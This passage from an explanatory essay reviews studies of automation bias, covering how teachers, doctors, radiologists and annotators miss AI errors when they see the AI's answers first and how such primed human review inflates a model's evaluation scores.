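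All of these results come from online workers who each checked ten figures. People who check hundreds of figures a day may become tired, or more trusting if most of the figures are right. Specialists would presumably do better with the reporting rules, though expertise does not always keep a checker from missing errors.

Without a blind arm, nobody can tell how many people would have broken the reporting rules in the same way on their own. For wrong digits, we can make a reasonable guess, because very few people copying a number from a table would turn 533 into 523, the same wrong number the AI gave. Nearly all of the 18 per cent who accepted such an error must have done so because the wrong number was already on the screen. They may have trusted it, glanced at the table too quickly, or not looked at all, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

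## Are teachers, doctors and other experts less affected?

The online workers who checked the emissions figures probably knew little about carbon accounting, so they had little knowledge to help them spot a wrong answer. Experts can compare a suggestion with what they already know. Researchers have tested how much this helps, mostly with doctors, but the largest recent experiment used teachers.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The exercise had five parts, and the teachers received a list showing which parts were correct. Each teacher saw one of two versions, chosen at random. One had four correct parts and deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and the other had one correct part and deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The study also randomly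 varied whether the teachers read that a colleague or an AI had given the mark.

Each teacher then chose a mark, and Goulas and colleagues measured how unfair it still was:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3, and one who gave the fair mark had a gap of 0.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, mark from "a colleague" | Average gap, mark from "an AI" |
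|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The AI label made teachers more likely to let a harsh mark stand. The difference in the table is 0.20 points, or 14 per cent. Goulas and colleagues report 22 per cent, because the difference rises to 0.30 points when they adjust for the teachers' subjects, regions and backgrounds. With random assignment, such adjustments should change little, so the true figure could easily be closer to 14 per cent. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

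Every teacher saw the 5, so the experiment isolates the effect of trust in the source. It can't measure how much seeing a mark affects teachers, because no group graded without seeing one. A teacher who saw no mark might also have given 4 to an exercise worth 2, out of sympathy for the student. Several teachers commented that illness, learning difficulties or a troubled home would affect the marks they gave.

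Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Their analysis attributes 73 per cent of the label's effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. This explanation is shaky, because the teachers rated the grader only after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the suggested mark was harsh.

The label had a clearer effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between these subgroups are uncertain. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference. The task required little skill at marking, since anyone could work out the fair mark by counting the correct parts. A study of whether expertise helps people find errors would need tasks where finding them takes expertise.

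### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers have more often varied the advice itself than whether it was labelled as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all of the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. The AI label's modest effect on Greek teachers therefore doesn't mean that wrong suggestions themselves have a modest effect.

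Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received unaltered suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases.

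The doctors with the altered suggestions scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. They also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often (76.1 per cent against 90.5). These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference in first-choice diagnoses was about 29 percentage points on the three with altered suggestions.

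Some of that difference reflects the loss of good advice, since the doctors in the comparison group had correct suggestions for every case and may have done better than they would have alone. A study reported by McKnight's Senior Living can separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice, because it also measured clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0 per cent. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with an ordinary AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one. Explanations of the biased model's predictions recovered only 2.3 of those points, a gain that could be due to chance.

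*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) also found that inaccurate AI predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. Clinicians who saw these predictions made the right decision 50 per cent of the time. In another group, where the AI withheld some of its predictions, the figure was 55 per cent. But when a prediction was missing, clinicians were more likely to fail to treat patients who needed it. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

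Warnings about particular cases seem more useful than a general course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The doctors may have become more careful, but the traffic light gave them new information about which suggestions to doubt, so they could have improved simply by deferring to the three models instead of ChatGPT.

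### How much experience helps

The most widely cited figures on experience still come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how the study's 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

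| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted more of the wrong suggestions, but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with one. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, so the table overstates how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

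A later mammography study tracked where radiologists looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less, and expertise is of little use to a radiologist who doesn't look closely at the relevant part of the image.

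A study of brain scans had a more encouraging result for experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. Each read the same 20 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

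Three of the radiologists were residents with a year or less of experience in reading brain scans. When they read the scans without the AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 judgments that there was no aneurysm at the spots the AI had falsely marked. With the AI, they were certain in only 7. Three very experienced neuroradiologists were certain in 19 of 30 judgments both with and without the AI. With so few people in each group, one unusual reader could affect the result, but it is more informative than the 2023 table because it includes a comparison with unaided reading.

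The residents also benefited most from the AI. They found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

Doctors who recognise an AI's false alarm may still feel unable to ignore it. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that the possible legal consequences would make them feel obliged to follow up a spot the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. A patient could then have an unnecessary examination although the doctor had spotted the AI's error.

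Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found an even larger difference between junior and senior trainees. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step for the patient 77.3 per cent of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3 per cent of the time when it was deliberately wrong. The figures for advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, hardly differed (90.7 and 89.3 per cent).

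This experiment made the AI's errors unusually easy for a trained person to recognise. The residents read descriptions of the images, so they only had to decide what the findings meant. The wrong estimates also differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. An advanced resident who knows that the described findings usually mean cancer has a good reason to dismiss a low estimate. It can be unclear what a real mammogram shows, which may be one reason the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study made so many more mistakes.

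### Better averages and missed AI errors

AI can mislead experts in some cases and still make them more accurate overall. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

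Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening. Both procedures cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), although that difference could be due to chance.

This is strong evidence for the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show that radiologists are good at catching the AI's mistakes. Radiologists in the AI group may have missed some cancers because the software gave them no reason to look harder, or because there was no second reader. The overall result would still improve if the software helped them find a larger number of other cancers.

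An experiment on skin disease shows both effects in the same doctors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, saw a language model's answer with passages from medical texts, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The counts that Chanda and colleagues give make it possible to work out what happened when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

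| AI's answer | Number of decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The change in the average depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = (share of right answers × gain) − (share of wrong answers × loss)

For these physicians, the net gain is 0.875 × 16.1 − 0.125 × 18.5, or 11.8 percentage points. A wrong answer hurt slightly more than a right answer helped, but right answers were seven times as common.

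Suppose the physicians reacted the same way to a system that was right 95 per cent of the time. Their average gain would grow to about 14 points. But when the system was wrong, they would still give up about a third of the correct answers they had reached on their own. Patients would be better off with the more accurate system, but the physicians would be no better at catching its remaining errors. A hospital therefore can't use an improvement in average accuracy to judge how well its doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

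The physicians abandoned 23 correct answers, but in six of those cases the AI had also given the correct answer, so bad advice did not cause the change. People sometimes abandon a correct answer when they reconsider it on their own. The study had no group that reconsidered without seeing the AI's answer, so it can't show how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

The passages from medical texts seemed to make a large difference. When physicians thought that at least one passage supported the AI's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they thought that none did, they abandoned it in only 2 of 25. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already leaned towards that answer may have been more inclined to think the passages supported it. Even so, a quotation that is about the right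 disease but doesn't settle the question can make a wrong answer harder to reject.

The way a language model presents its answer may also matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone. A single diagnosis and a list of five possible diagnoses brought smaller gains that could be due to chance. Radiologists who saw the list gave its first diagnosis 63 to 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong, while those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time.

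That comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in each format. The step-by-step version was also right in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for the first diagnosis on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

Experts can also repeat an AI's error without being misled by it. In a randomised trial with pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counted 120 wrong AI predictions among 5,264 diagnoses. The pathologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 93 of the 120 cases, an undercorrection rate of 78 per cent. However, in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The AI turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in only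 the other 12. It mostly failed on cases that the pathologists also got wrong on their own, so it did little extra harm, but they could not catch most of its errors.

### Firm knowledge and close calls

Expertise seems to protect people most when a wrong suggestion conflicts with something they know firmly. The advanced residents knew what the described findings meant, and the neuroradiologists could recognise a harmless loop in a blood vessel. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, an expert gets more information from the same image, as the clerk does from a clearer telephone line, though some cases are unclear even to experts.

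Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, chose six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for 228 American critical care physicians. The physicians had to decide on fluids and on drugs to raise blood pressure. Without AI, they chose between them an average of nearly eight different treatments per case, and a panel of experts considered only 47.1 per cent of their choices optimal.

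The AI was worse, and physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8 per cent of the time. Yet physicians chose the recommended treatment in 26.8 per cent of decisions when they had seen the recommendation, compared with 8.0 per cent when they hadn't. This shift was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

Yet 56.3 per cent of the physicians' decisions were optimal, at least as good a result as when they worked alone, though the improvement could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often changed the dose or combination slightly instead of rejecting the advice, and these adjusted treatments were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further from the recommendation. Such adjustments could sometimes improve bad advice, but they would not help in a task with only a right or a wrong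 answer, such as deciding whether a scan shows an aneurysm.

Other studies also suggest that experts are more easily influenced when the material is difficult. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an AI assistant improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. This influence can also be useful. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* found that AI improved emergency specialists' performance by 42.6 points in subtle cases of collapsed lung. By contrast, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. A suggestion probably helps or harms experts less when they already know the answer.

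This pattern comes mainly from comparing different experiments. A direct test would give the same experts equally wrong suggestions on clear and unclear cases, with a blind arm for both. The Greek teachers are a partial exception, since they had all the information they needed and some still left the harsh mark too low. But marking allows some discretion, and a teacher may see a harsh mark as strict rather than mistaken. Fingerprint examiners have changed their conclusions about smudged or incomplete prints, which also leave room for judgment.

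A hospital can therefore expect a specialist to catch an AI's obvious mistakes more reliably than its errors in cases where the right decision is unclear. Sivaraman and colleagues report that clinicians most want AI support in complex cases, where its errors are hardest for them to recognise.

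## What happens to an AI's test scores when the human graders have seen its answers?

When graders who have seen an AI's answer repeat its mistake, they mark the answer correct, and the AI gets a higher test score than it should.

To score a model, developers compare its output with *reference labels*, the answers they treat as correct. In the usual procedure, described in *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), people label a set of examples, the model learns from most of them, and developers test how well it predicts the labels on the rest. Many language models now need no special training for a task, but developers still need reference labels to measure how well the models perform.

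Suppose a model has to find every mention of an employer in 100 quotations about vaccination. Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare theme, because a model that never finds it would still be right about most quotations. Researchers often use the F1 score instead. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that match the reference, with recall, the share of the reference labels that the model found:

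F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

People working without suggestions give the label to 10 quotations. The model also gives it to 10, but only 5 of the quotations are in both sets. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5.

Now a different group makes the reference labels by reviewing the model's output. They accept 4 of its 5 extra labels and notice 3 of the 5 quotations it missed. The reference then contains 12 labels (5 + 4 + 3), and the model has 9 of them. Precision is 9/10, recall is 9/12, and F1 is 0.82, although the model's answers haven't changed.

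### Scoring a model against its own corrected output

Speech recognition researchers sometimes make reference transcripts by having people correct a system's output. For *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), the researchers ran every recording through Whisper, one of the systems they were testing, and two people, working separately, corrected Whisper's text. Harrington and colleagues likewise measured CrisperWhisper's error rate against a corrected copy of its own transcript. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) had already warned that this procedure can introduce bias, depending on how conscientious the transcriber is. The experiments on priming suggest that even a conscientious transcriber may miss errors.

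Medical researchers have names for this problem. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call it "diagnostic review bias" when the person who reads the reference test already knows the result of the test under study. "Incorporation bias" occurs when the test under study forms part of the reference. In one of their examples, researchers wanted to know how well X-rays and CT scans detect a faulty shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, but the neurosurgeons had looked at the same X-rays and scans before deciding.

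A model can also influence the reference labels if developers use it to choose the annotators. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of labelled car adverts, planned to flag annotators who agreed poorly with both a language model and their peers. This rule flagged nobody, so the project removed two annotator accounts for poor agreement with the model alone and replaced their 30 records with the model's labels. Agreement between people and the model then rose slightly (from 0.687 to 0.693, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), as it was bound to, because 30 of the "human" records now came from the model. The replacements were probably improvements in this case, since the removed records included the word "Alarm" linked to a power socket and a leather steering wheel.

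### The New York experiment

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop*, the study with a human baseline mentioned at the start, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how much an AI's suggestions can inflate its score. They took 200 quotations from group conversations about COVID-19 in New York and asked people to mark which of 20 themes appeared in each. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme became a reference label if at least three of them chose it.

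One group, the blind arm, saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text under the quotation, and a third saw the same line with a note that it came from an AI. For a fourth group, the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's labels among the options. The researchers also repeated the plain-text version with a different model, Llama 3.1, and with 200 quotations from Boston. The published version counts 350 annotators, while the preprint gave 410. (The lower figure fits the design, in which 350 people labelling 20 quotations each would produce the 7,000 annotations that both versions report.)

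The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also chose:

| Annotators who chose the label | Blind arm | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38 per cent comes from the group with highlighted labels. People still followed the suggestions when told that an AI had made them, so they were not simply mistaking the suggestions for a person's work.

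Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against each set of majority labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 with the blind arm's labels and 0.79 with labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen Llama's suggestions. The increase was generally largest for themes on which GPT-4 and the blind annotators had disagreed most. For health education and support, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. For discussion of life after the pandemic, it was 0.81 with both sets of labels.

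Someone using the labels to study vaccination would also have drawn different conclusions. The blind annotators found only 4 quotations in which people based their decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, annotators found 19, as many as for the wish to get back to normal. According to the preprint's appendix, GPT-4 itself had given this label to only 12 quotations. Seeing the theme suggested may therefore have made annotators more inclined to use it elsewhere, much as "Adelaide bank account" led listeners to hear "bank" in another part of the recording. (Other figures in the same appendix table are inconsistent, so the 12 may be a mistake.)

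People who did not see GPT-4's labels spent about 54 seconds on each quotation, and those who did spent between 66 and 79. Some of the difference may come from an extra question that asked the second group to rate the suggestions. That group also felt they understood the community better, but they did no better on questions that tested whether they had understood the task.

The annotators were crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, so we can't assume the same increase for specialists or for questions with clear answers. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that researchers already know not to evaluate a model on labels it has influenced. They expect such evaluations to happen anyway, because "human review" of a model's output sounds like an independent check.

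### Why agreement between annotators can mislead

Researchers usually can't look up the right answer, so they treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. This is sensible when annotators work separately, because they can go wrong in many ways and will seldom all make the same mistake. But if they have all seen the same suggestions, they may agree because they accepted the same wrong ones, and they would agree perfectly if they approved everything without reading it.

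A majority vote removes individual mistakes, but it does not solve this problem and can make it worse, because it magnifies an influence that pushes everyone in the same direction. Suppose each annotator has a 30 per cent chance of giving a quotation a certain label without seeing a suggestion. The chance that at least three out of five choose that label is 16 per cent. If a suggestion raises each annotator's chance to 70 per cent, the chance of a majority for that label rises to 84 per cent.

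Beck and colleagues point out that studies reporting high quality with pre-filled labels often measured quality by agreement, and so may have overestimated it. But suggestions can also increase agreement by helping people avoid mistakes. Before building the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammatical labels, its creators compared labelling from scratch with correcting a program's labels. People who worked from scratch disagreed with each other twice as often and made about 50 per cent more errors.

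*Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) found both effects in a small experiment with the same kind of text. Two annotators labelled each word in 50 sentences as a noun, adjective and so on. Later they labelled the same sentences again, this time with suggested labels, half from a program that was 96.4 per cent accurate and half from one that was 81.6 per cent accurate.

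The weaker annotator's accuracy rose with both programs, from 94.1 to 97.1 per cent with the good one and from 94.6 to 95.2 per cent with the poor one. The stronger annotator's accuracy barely changed with the good program (98.4 to 98.2 per cent) but fell from 98.1 to 95.8 per cent with the poor one. Because the errors were so obvious, Fort and Sagot attribute the fall to lapses in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated more when working from scratch.

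With the good program, agreement between the annotators rose from 0.947 to 0.983. But each annotator now labelled four past participles as adjectives, a mistake the program also tended to make. The stronger annotator had made this mistake at most once in all 50 sentences when working from scratch. If both annotators mislabelled the same four words, those errors counted as agreement.

### Two programs that each won on their own labels

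Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, showed how letting annotators see a program's answers affects a comparison between programs. They used two parsers, which are programs that work out which other word each word in a sentence depends on and how, for example as its subject or object. Five trained students at MIT annotated 360 sentences written by people learning English.

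For each sentence, one student labelled the grammar from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two more students reviewed parser output, one from a parser called Turbo and the other from one called RBG. Reviewers did not know whether the labels came from a person or a program. This produced three sets of reference labels. Berzak and colleagues scored both parsers on each set, counting a word as correct only if the parser got both the dependency and its type right.

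| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed human labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Reviewed Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Reviewed RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human labels, but each outscored the other when people made the labels by correcting its output. A researcher could have made either parser win by choosing which one's output to correct. One of the parsers, Turbo, had over a third fewer apparent errors when people started from its output.

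Each parser also did better on the other's corrected output than on the human labels. Berzak and colleagues attribute this to tendencies that parsers share. If a reviewer accepts Turbo's answer, RBG gets credit whenever it gives the same one. Labels influenced by one language model may likewise raise other models' scores. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that language models agree more with one another than with labels made by people. In the New York experiment, Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against the blind annotators'.

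The fifth student judged the places where the sets of labels differed, without knowing where any label came from. The student preferred the human-based label in 57 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. The figure was 74 to 85 per cent when a reviewer had accepted an answer that only one parser gave, and 52 to 58 per cent when both parsers had given the accepted answer.

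This suggests that accepting answers that only one parser gave made the labels worse, while the answers the parsers shared were nearly as good as the human ones. Part of the increase in the other parser's score may therefore be deserved. The quality comparison also favoured the human labels, because two people had worked on each one, but only one person had worked on each corrected parser label. All five students had trained together, so the judge may have shared some of the annotators' habits.

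### Did the suggestions make the labels better?

The New York experiment had no such judge, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been right. In a preliminary exercise, people working without suggestions reached only low to medium agreement about the themes. They may have overlooked some themes, in which case GPT-4 would have lost points for finding them.

Evidence suggests that models notice things people miss. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' characteristics, found that a language model caught examples annotators had overlooked, such as the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a language model labelled evaluative language more accurately than trainee linguists and about as well as a senior researcher. However, the study found agreement too low to treat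 either human or machine labels as reliable training data.

Seeing a model's output may also help people decide what they are looking for. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes "criteria drift", in which people refine their standards as they grade and some standards depend on the answers they see. The blind annotators may therefore have worked with a less developed idea of each theme.

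The F1 scores would rise whether the suggestions led people to the true labels or people copied each model's mistakes, so the scores can't show which happened. Schroeder and colleagues found that the two models' F1 against each other was 0.62, which is consistent with the first explanation. If 0.79 was each model's true score and the models made unrelated mistakes, we would expect about 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.62.

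A better test would compare the labels made with and without suggestions against the judgments of people who had not seen the suggestions. If the suggestions improved the labels, these people should prefer the assisted labels when they don't know which are which. Researchers can also plant wrong suggestions and count how many the graders accept.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, used a separate comparison group and also planted errors. Eighteen professional translators marked mistakes in machine-translated news articles, first from scratch and then by revising existing marks, without knowing whether those came from themselves, a colleague or an AI. In nearly every comparison, their AI-assisted marks agreed better than their from-scratch marks with the marks other translators had made without AI. If they had only copied the AI's peculiar mistakes, this agreement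 should have fallen.

This is good evidence that suggestions can improve experts' labels, though it probably exaggerates the benefit. The translators who revised the AI's marks had already marked the same translations from scratch, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the translations a second time. Revising their own marks also increased their agreement with other translators. A group that marked everything twice from scratch would have shown how much a second look helps.

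The translators also accepted some bad suggestions. Riley and colleagues planted false marks by labelling random words that the human translators had not marked as serious translation mistakes. The translators left 13 per cent of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 25 per cent in English–German. A few people account for much of this, including one who kept 79 per cent. Random marks should be fairly easy to reject, so translators might accept a good model's plausible mistakes more often.

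### More accurate labels can give a less fair score

Suggestions can make labels more accurate but unsuitable for scoring. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. One group of people works without suggestions and also gets 80 right, and wrong answers never match one another. A second group starts from A's answers, fixes 10 of A's 20 mistakes and leaves the correct answers alone.

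| How people made the reference labels | Correct labels | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| By reviewing A's answers | 90% | 90% | 72% |

Both models should score 80 per cent. The blind labels score them equally but too low, because a correct answer loses a point whenever the label is wrong. The reviewed labels are more accurate, but every remaining error matches one of A's answers, so A scores 18 points higher than B. For the same reasons, GPT-4's 0.47 in the New York experiment was probably too low and its 0.79 too high.

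Reviewing doesn't always raise a score. When each question has one right answer, the result depends on both kinds of checking error:

measured accuracy = true accuracy + (share of wrong answers × undercorrection rate) − (share of right answers × overcorrection rate)

In the death-certificate study, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. A reviewer who rarely rejects anything will inflate the model's score. The more accurate the model is, the less its score can be inflated, because it makes fewer mistakes for reviewers to miss.

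Evidence from experts is still incomplete. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, found that experts who extract details of events from news reports adopted 60 per cent of an AI's suggestions, but the adoption rate doesn't show how many of the suggestions should have been adopted. In *ROBoto2* (2025), experts edit a model's assessments of whether clinical trials are at risk of bias. Its developers can count the edits, but they acknowledge that seeing the model's answers may have influenced the experts, and leave measuring this influence to future work. The emissions study by Beck and colleagues had known answers, but no experts and no group that worked without seeing the AI's answers. Researchers would need a study with all three to find out how much review inflates scores on factual tasks.

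Some projects already collect human judgments before showing the model's answers, which takes more work. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators recorded their own answers first. An expert then reviewed a selection of cases, focusing on disagreements, and the revised labels became the reference.

Having an expert review only the answers on which the annotator and the model disagree can favour the model, even though the first judgments are independent. The model's score rises if the expert sides with the model and stays the same if the expert sides with the annotator. It can never fall, because nobody rechecks the answers that the annotator and the model both got wrong.

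*TalkTag* (2026), a paper on a system that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech, took precautions against both problems. Its reviewer judged disagreements without knowing which answer came from the model and which from the reference labels. The test on new speech also included a check of 2,200 randomly sampled utterances in which the system had found no errors.

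## How much is a checker's agreement worth as evidence?

Someone who relies on a checked answer wants to know how much the check has raised the chance that the answer is right. That depends on how often the checker agrees with right answers and how often she agrees with wrong ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the *likelihood ratio* of her agreement:

likelihood ratio = P(checker agrees | answer is right) / P(checker agrees | answer is wrong)

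When a checker agrees with an answer, we multiply the odds that it was right before the check by a ratio. The top of the ratio is one minus her overcorrection rate, and the bottom is her undercorrection rate. A clerk who approves every transcript without listening agrees with 100 per cent of the right ones and 100 per cent of the wrong ones, so her ratio is 1 and her approval doesn't change the odds.

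Suppose an AI answers yes/no questions and is right 95 per cent of the time, so the odds that any one answer is right are 19 to 1. A checker answers the same questions without seeing the AI's answers, and she is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the AI is. She therefore agrees with 80 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, so she is four times as likely to agree when the AI is right as when it is wrong. When she agrees, the odds rise to 76 to 1, and the chance that the AI's answer is wrong falls from 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

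A primed checker, who sees the AI's answers first, accepts 95 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. She is only about 1.6 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If 5 per cent of the AI's answers are wrong, 3.2 per cent of the answers she approves will be wrong. These rates are invented, but checkers in several of the experiments described earlier did miss half of the errors or more.

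| Out of 10,000 AI answers | Independent checker | Primed checker |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and she agrees | 7,600 | 9,025 |
| Wrong, but she agrees | 100 | 300 |
| Right, but she disagrees | 1,900 | 475 |
| Wrong, and she disagrees | 400 | 200 |

The primed checker lets through three times as many errors as the independent checker, but a manager might well prefer her. Her verdicts are correct more often, 92 per cent of the time against 80, and she disputes fewer answers, about 7 per cent against 23.

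Her disagreement, however, is stronger evidence than the independent checker's. She is eight times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one (40 per cent against 5), while the independent checker is only four times as likely. If someone who usually goes along with the AI rejects an answer, there is a good chance that it is wrong.

The clerk with the 200 noisy messages shows the same trade-off. Without a suggestion, she answered "bank" 70 per cent of the time when the word was "bank" and 30 per cent of the time when it was "back", a ratio of 2.3. When the screen showed "bank", those rates rose to 88 and 55 per cent, and the ratio fell to 1.6. Her "bank" answers therefore became weaker evidence of the actual word, while her "back" answers became stronger evidence.

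Real checkers can achieve a ratio higher than 1.6. The dependent checkers in the death-certificate study were good coders and expected a review. They accepted nearly 99 per cent of the right codes and 31 per cent of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 3.2. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb is that dependent checkers leave half of the errors in place, which implies a ratio of at most 2.

Independent agreement is much stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. Someone who transcribes a word from scratch can get it wrong in many ways, so her mistakes may seldom match the software's. If she is right 80 per cent of the time and only a tenth of her mistakes match the software's, she agrees with 80 per cent of its correct answers and 2 per cent of its errors, a ratio of 40. Agreement from a checker who only approves or rejects the software's word does not gain this extra weight.

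This assumes that the independent checker is as accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong as on those it gets right. Often she isn't, because some questions are hard for both of them. In the lung pathology trial, the AI mostly failed on cases that the pathologists also got wrong by themselves. If the checker's accuracy falls to 50 per cent on the AI's errors, her ratio drops to about 1.6, no better than the primed checker's. Hiding the AI's answer keeps it from influencing her, but they can still make the same mistakes for other reasons.

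### More checkers

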